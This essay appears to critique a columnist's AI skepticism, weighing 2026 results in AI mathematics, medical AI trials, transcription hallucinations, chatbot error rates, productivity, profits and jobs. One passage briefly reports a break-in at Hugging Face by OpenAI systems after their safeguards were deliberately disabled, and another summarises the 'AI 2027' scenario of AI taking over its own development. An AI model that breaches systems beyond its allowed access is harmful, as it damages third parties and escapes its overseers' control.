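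This is a good record, but much of it concerns machines that have to move around in the physical world. A "no earlier than" prediction also fails only when a technology arrives early, so a forecaster who picks distant dates will seldom be wrong. Brooks has one clear success and one apparent miss on AI itself, both in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, from January 2024. In 2018 he predicted that AI's next major advance would arrive between 2023 and 2027, without saying what form it would take, and Hiltzik counts the emergence of LLMs in 2023 as fulfilling the prediction. Brooks also warned that another "AI winter," a slump in enthusiasm for the field, might be imminent, but almost three years later it hasn't come.

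Like Hiltzik, Brooks attributes chatbot errors to the way LLMs predict text, and he doubts that more training will necessarily make things better. "Boxing things in does," he wrote, meaning putting guardrails around the models. Hiltzik thinks Brooks favors LLMs built for a single field, such as coding or hardware design.

### What the models did next

Brooks was right about the value of boxes, but later results in mathematics make his doubts about training look too strong. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"

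In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

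An LLM could not have copied this proof from its training data, because the proof did not yet exist. "Pattern matching" may still be a fair name for what LLMs do, but if so, pattern matching can produce new mathematics, and the phrase no longer implies the limit that Hiltzik drew from it. Lean also rejects false steps however fluent they look, so Emily Bender's worry about form passing for substance does not apply to these proofs. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence against a hard limit on reasoning. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots have stopped stating falsehoods, because most questions people ask chatbots have no checker like Lean.

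Gary Marcus told Hiltzik that the errors would stay until "some new technology" arrived, and Marcus could reply that it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of progress: training on more text, rewarding models for good answers, giving them more computing time per question, and building software that lets them work as agents. Only some of this is scaling in the sense that Marcus and Hiltzik criticized. But all four have kept working so far, which a reader of the August 2025 column would not have expected.

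Todd also scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This complicates Hiltzik's argument, which treats these leaders as the main source of hype. They had a motive to exaggerate, but their forecasts over this period were more accurate than those of people without that motive.

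The boldest forecasts ran ahead of events. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over their own development and become superintelligent within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is harsher. He compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of the research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks overestimated this length by a factor of 33 compared with OpenAI's data and 41 compared with Google's, and *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100. This gives some support to Hiltzik's suspicion of grand claims, since a model can do far better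 on a benchmark than in messy work. But Naam describes the real capabilities as impressive, and the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI were getting longer.

### Whether it all comes down to people

In October 2026, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result but before the Riemann proof, Hiltzik made a different argument, that everything people attribute to AI "boils down at some level to human activity." He cited two disputes over credit as support.

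In his complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher would not tell him whether the model's training had involved user data, Scientific American reports. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that scientists who use these tools on unpublished work have reason to care about the answer. Hiltzik could have found firmer evidence of a human contribution in what OpenAI told reporters. Its researchers carried key ideas between teams of AI agents, "like a bumble bee," according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

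The other dispute concerns an enzyme that Anthropic credited Claude with discovering. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the enzyme pattern and revealed its work to Claude while using it as a tool. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. The first claim doesn't address a complaint about a private conversation, but the other two would rebut it if true. Even if both complaints are justified, they show only that people supplied important ideas in two cases.

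A result from later that month is a better test. 3-SAT is a famous problem in computer science, which is to determine whether any choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods exist, but most researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, puts the worst-case time at exponential. If ten more variables doubled the work, for instance, every further ten would double it again. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time is 2 to a power that becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. With this method, it takes more and more extra variables, on average, to double the work as the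 problems get larger.

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with no human input," in Anthropic's words, after producing 14 million tokens, or fragments of text. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and Lean can check a version of the proof. The paper's label describes the text as primarily AI-generated, with humans understanding "some parts" of it.

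An earlier result from 2026 shows how little a person may need to contribute. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself and found a new bound, but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself." Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work.

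Hiltzik's statement, which he qualifies with "at some level," is true if it means only that people built and run these models and trained them on centuries of human mathematics. But in that sense it would be true of any machine, however capable, so it cannot show that AI's abilities are modest. If it means that people must supply the decisive ideas, the 3-SAT algorithm is a counterexample.

Hiltzik uses the argument to reject forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity, although the RAND researchers he cites acknowledge that such threats "cannot be ruled out." He is more convincing about who is responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards to see what its systems would do. OpenAI is responsible for that decision even if the systems worked out every step by themselves.

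## AI in medicine, transcription and business

Hiltzik's February 2026 column on medicine covers a stethoscope that classifies heart sounds, software that reads breast X-rays, and a chatbot. These technologies have little in common apart from being called AI. The stethoscope and the X-ray software sometimes give wrong answers, but only the chatbot writes text and can therefore hallucinate. The other two are relevant to Hiltzik's separate claim that AI saves less work than its sellers promise.

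### The AI stethoscope

Hiltzik reports that about 100 British medical groups received the stethoscopes and that 40% stopped using them within a year, mainly because of the extra work. He adds that the devices detected some signs of heart failure better than ordinary stethoscopes. He omits the trial's main result, which is less favorable to the device than any of the findings he reports.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive the stethoscope or continue usual care. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals, and three algorithms each produce a yes-or-no result for one heart condition. Over 12 months, the 96 practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other 109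 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which was not a detectable difference.

Doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope, recording 12,725 examinations, or two or three a week per practice. Patients examined with it were nearly twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure, according to Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*. But the doctors chose whom to examine, and they probably chose people they were already worried about, so this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, and that after a year 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or rarely used it. Hiltzik's 40% may be the share that stopped completely.

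Kelshiker blames the extra steps and a poor fit with electronic records, which supports Hiltzik's point about workload. But the trial is weak evidence for his broader claim about labor, because it tested whether the stethoscope found disease earlier, not whether it saved doctors time.

### Breast X-rays

Two radiologists read each mammogram in the Dutch screening program. In *AI as an independent second reader*, Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran AI software on 42,236 mammograms from 2016 to 2018 and combined its results with one radiologist's original decision. They used a cancer registry to identify which women had cancer or developed it during the next four years. No radiologist in the study used AI, although Hiltzik wrote that radiologists using AI did as well at finding cancers as two radiologists working together.

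Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* that the combination flagged 60.2% of the cancers, compared with 51.7% for two radiologists. It also would have called back 5.0% of the women instead of 2.9%, which is 868 more recalls for about 50 more cancers flagged. These women were not actually called back, so nobody knows how many of the cancers a follow-up examination would have found.

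Hiltzik quotes the study's lead author as saying that AI misses some cancers that radiologists catch but finds "a similar number" that they miss. He takes this as a sign that the software was inconsistent, but it is better read as the reason for using both, since radiologists and software that make different mistakes catch more cancers together. His September 2024 column had cited a British study of 1,020 mammograms in which the software did much worse. People found 18 cancers that the software missed, and the software found only two that people missed. The Dutch study is about 40 times as large.

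AI could also plausibly save labor in mammography. Radboudumc, the Dutch hospital that led the study, estimates that replacing the second radiologist with AI could save several million euros a year. Sweden already does this and brings in a second radiologist only when the software is uncertain. The Netherlands does not, because its computer systems aren't ready.

### A heart-health grade from ChatGPT

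Hiltzik's evidence about chatbots comes from Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post technology columnist. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), Fowler describes giving ChatGPT Health ten years of data from his watch and asking for a simple score for his heart health, which came back as an F. His doctor told him he was at very low risk of a heart attack, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called the grade "baseless." ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen his body can use during exercise, and independent researchers have found that such estimates are 13% too low on average.

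Fowler then asked ChatGPT the same question repeatedly, and his grade moved between F and B. These contradictory answers are stronger evidence of a problem than the false alarm Hiltzik emphasizes, because recognizing the contradiction takes no medical knowledge. ChatGPT also lost track of Fowler's age and sex between conversations. Claude's grades varied less, from C to B−. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings and was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Fowler did find the chatbot useful for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

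This is one man's experience with an early version, so it can't show how often health chatbots mislead people. It does show that OpenAI let users have a product that gave grades it could not give reliably, when it could have declined. (ChatGPT did decline to estimate when Fowler would die.)

Topol expects much of this technology to be great eventually. He wants companies to put it through the same clinical testing as "a drug, a device, a diagnostic," partly because he fears that a few horror stories would discredit useful medical AI too. The stethoscope trial supports his position, because the algorithms already had regulatory approval and only testing in ordinary practices showed that handing out the device made no difference to diagnoses. American regulators are moving in the opposite direction. The head of the Food and Drug Administration said in January 2026 that its job was to "get out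 of the way," although he still wanted the agency to review AI that makes medical claims. OpenAI and Anthropic say that their chatbots only provide information.

In his column, Hiltzik cites a 90% error rate for an algorithm unrelated to chatbots. The figure comes from a pending lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth, the largest American medical insurer, used the algorithm to deny care to Medicare patients. The plaintiffs base the figure on denials that were reversed on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the rate for all denials could be much lower. UnitedHealth says that its clinicians make the decisions.

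### Transcripts of things nobody said

The February column also mentions an episode of the hospital drama *The Pitt* in which an AI charting tool invents a history of appendicitis. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides real evidence of this kind of error. The paper tests Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which is not a chatbot but also generates fluent text.

The researchers used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. Hallucinated text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, and checked those by hand. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had added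 words that nobody spoke. After a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat, it added one about a "blood-soaked stroller." About 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, an invented relationship or a false medical condition.

Even at a rate of 1.4%, many transcripts could contain an invented passage, because each conversation has many segments. Suppose each ten-second segment has a 1% chance of an invented passage, and the errors are independent. A 15-minute appointment has 90 segments, so the chance of at least one invention is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Inventions are also harder to notice than garbled words, because they read like ordinary speech. A doctor who reads the record a year later, or a judge who reads a transcript of a prison phone call, may have no reason to doubt an invented sentence about a drug or a threat.

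Whisper also hallucinated more often for speakers with aphasia, in 1.7% of their segments compared with 1.2% of other speakers' segments, and long pauses seem to be part of the reason. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech.

Whisper improved quickly on the original test, and by December 2023 only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations. Speech-to-text services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same segments. That comparison was unfair to Whisper because it used only segments Whisper had failed on, but the same researchers later tested a broader sample. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports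 hallucinations in at least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts from October 2023 and none from the five rivals. Hallucinations were therefore not inevitable in automatic transcription, and a hospital could have avoided much of the risk by choosing another product.

Fortune (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, even though OpenAI advised against using Whisper where errors could seriously affect decisions. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, so its error rate may have been different.

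### How often chatbots get facts wrong

Chatbots' error rates depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which its journalists reviewed answers from four AI assistants to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC articles, 19% introduced factual errors.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a study tested seven AI products on questions about how to vote. About 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude's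 answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the study said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

Two other tests from 2026 show how much error rates depend on what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers about voting were faulty, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), though longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

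These results support Hiltzik's first claim better than court cases do, because the testers also counted the right answers. They also mean that the claim still held in late 2026, after models had proved famous theorems. But they mostly lack a comparison with other sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

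### Whether checking cancels the savings

In September 2024, Hiltzik wrote that companies had found AI's usefulness "elusive" and might need extra workers to check its output. His main example was a chief executive's AI system for analyzing earnings calls, which was "60% right, 40% wrong." Hiltzik called such a system plainly worthless.

Whether an AI system saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, an AI system gets it right with probability *p*, and a checker always notices a failure and then does the whole job by hand. The expected time is the checking time plus (1 − *p*) × 10 hours, so AI saves time whenever checking takes less than *p* × 10 hours. If *p* is 60%, checking must take less than six hours. If someone has to listen to an earnings call again to check the AI's summary, the system is probably worthless, as Hiltzik says. If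 the output is a computer program with good tests, it could save most of a day.

The Remote Labor Index suggests how far *p* has risen. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in "Remote Labor Index," gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2," reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At these rates, the limit on checking time in the example above rises from 15 minutes to just over four hours. Hiltzik's objection was close to decisive for this kind of work in 2025. It no longer is, although most of the projects still fail. Freelance projects also have a written brief and a clear end, which much office work lacks.

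Hiltzik also cited a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which people who used GPT-4 did 23% worse than a control group at solving a business problem. He didn't mention that in the same experiment, people who used it did about 40% better at developing product ideas. More recently, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the analytics company ActivTrak found that AI users work 90 minutes more per day than other employees. This is weak evidence about productivity, since busy people may be more likely to use AI, and nobody measured what they got done.

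Hiltzik cited a forecast by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.5% in total over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks in that time and cut their cost by about 14%. He multiplied the two to get roughly 0.66%, then lowered the result because some tasks are hard for AI to learn. The forecast runs to about 2034, so it is too early to judge. The 4.6% now looks low, given results on the Remote Labor Index. But the gains so far are concentrated in a few American industries that use AI heavily, where output per worker is climbing fast, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

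### Profits and share prices

Hiltzik's columns on the AI bubble tend not to separate whether a tool works, whether it makes money for its buyers, and whether its seller's shares are overpriced. These questions can have different answers, since a working tool may not make its buyers any money, and the seller's shares can be overpriced even if it does.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that a quarter of US businesses now use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Adoption alone doesn't refute Hiltzik, who said in 2024 that companies were buying AI for fear of missing out. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) supports him better, since only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had not grown.

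In August 2025 Hiltzik wrote that no AI lab was making a profit. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so the operating loss was about 3% of revenue. Customers are very unlikely to have increased their spending twelvefold on something they had found no use for. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It needs much more growth to afford that, and its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth had slowed to 47%.

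The crash Hiltzik told readers to prepare for has not come. In 2024 he quoted Goldman Sachs analysts who expected technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over several years, "with so far little to show for it." Goldman now expects spending to exceed that in 2026 alone, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *高盛AI报告* (2026), so more money is at risk if he is right. Because he gave no date, the lack of a crash so far is only weak evidence against him. Neither better models nor higher revenue can show that the companies' shares are worth their price.

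### Two statements about jobs

In August 2025 Hiltzik treated predictions of mass job losses as part of the hype. In October 2026 he listed job losses among the "real, present-day harms" of the AI industry, without giving figures or mentioning his earlier skepticism.

The two statements are compatible if the losses are real but much smaller than predicted, as the figures roughly suggest. American companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Wilkins reports that only about 1,200 of the AI layoffs came in October. The losses are concentrated in fields such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Over the same period, data centers added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the normal trend, though many of these will end when the buildings are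 finished. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman considers the wave delayed.

The October statement is harder to reconcile with his claim that AI saves little labor. If AI can't do the work, it's unclear why companies would need fewer people. Managers may have believed the hype and cut jobs too early, or blamed AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. That explanation would fit everything Hiltzik has written, but he doesn't argue it. Alternatively, AI may now do some of the work, in which case he should have revised the older claim.

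The crash Hiltzik predicts could prove him wrong about jobs. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have tended to hold off on automation layoffs until downturns, and he expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. A burst bubble could therefore speed up job losses, as Rosalsky (2026) points out in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*
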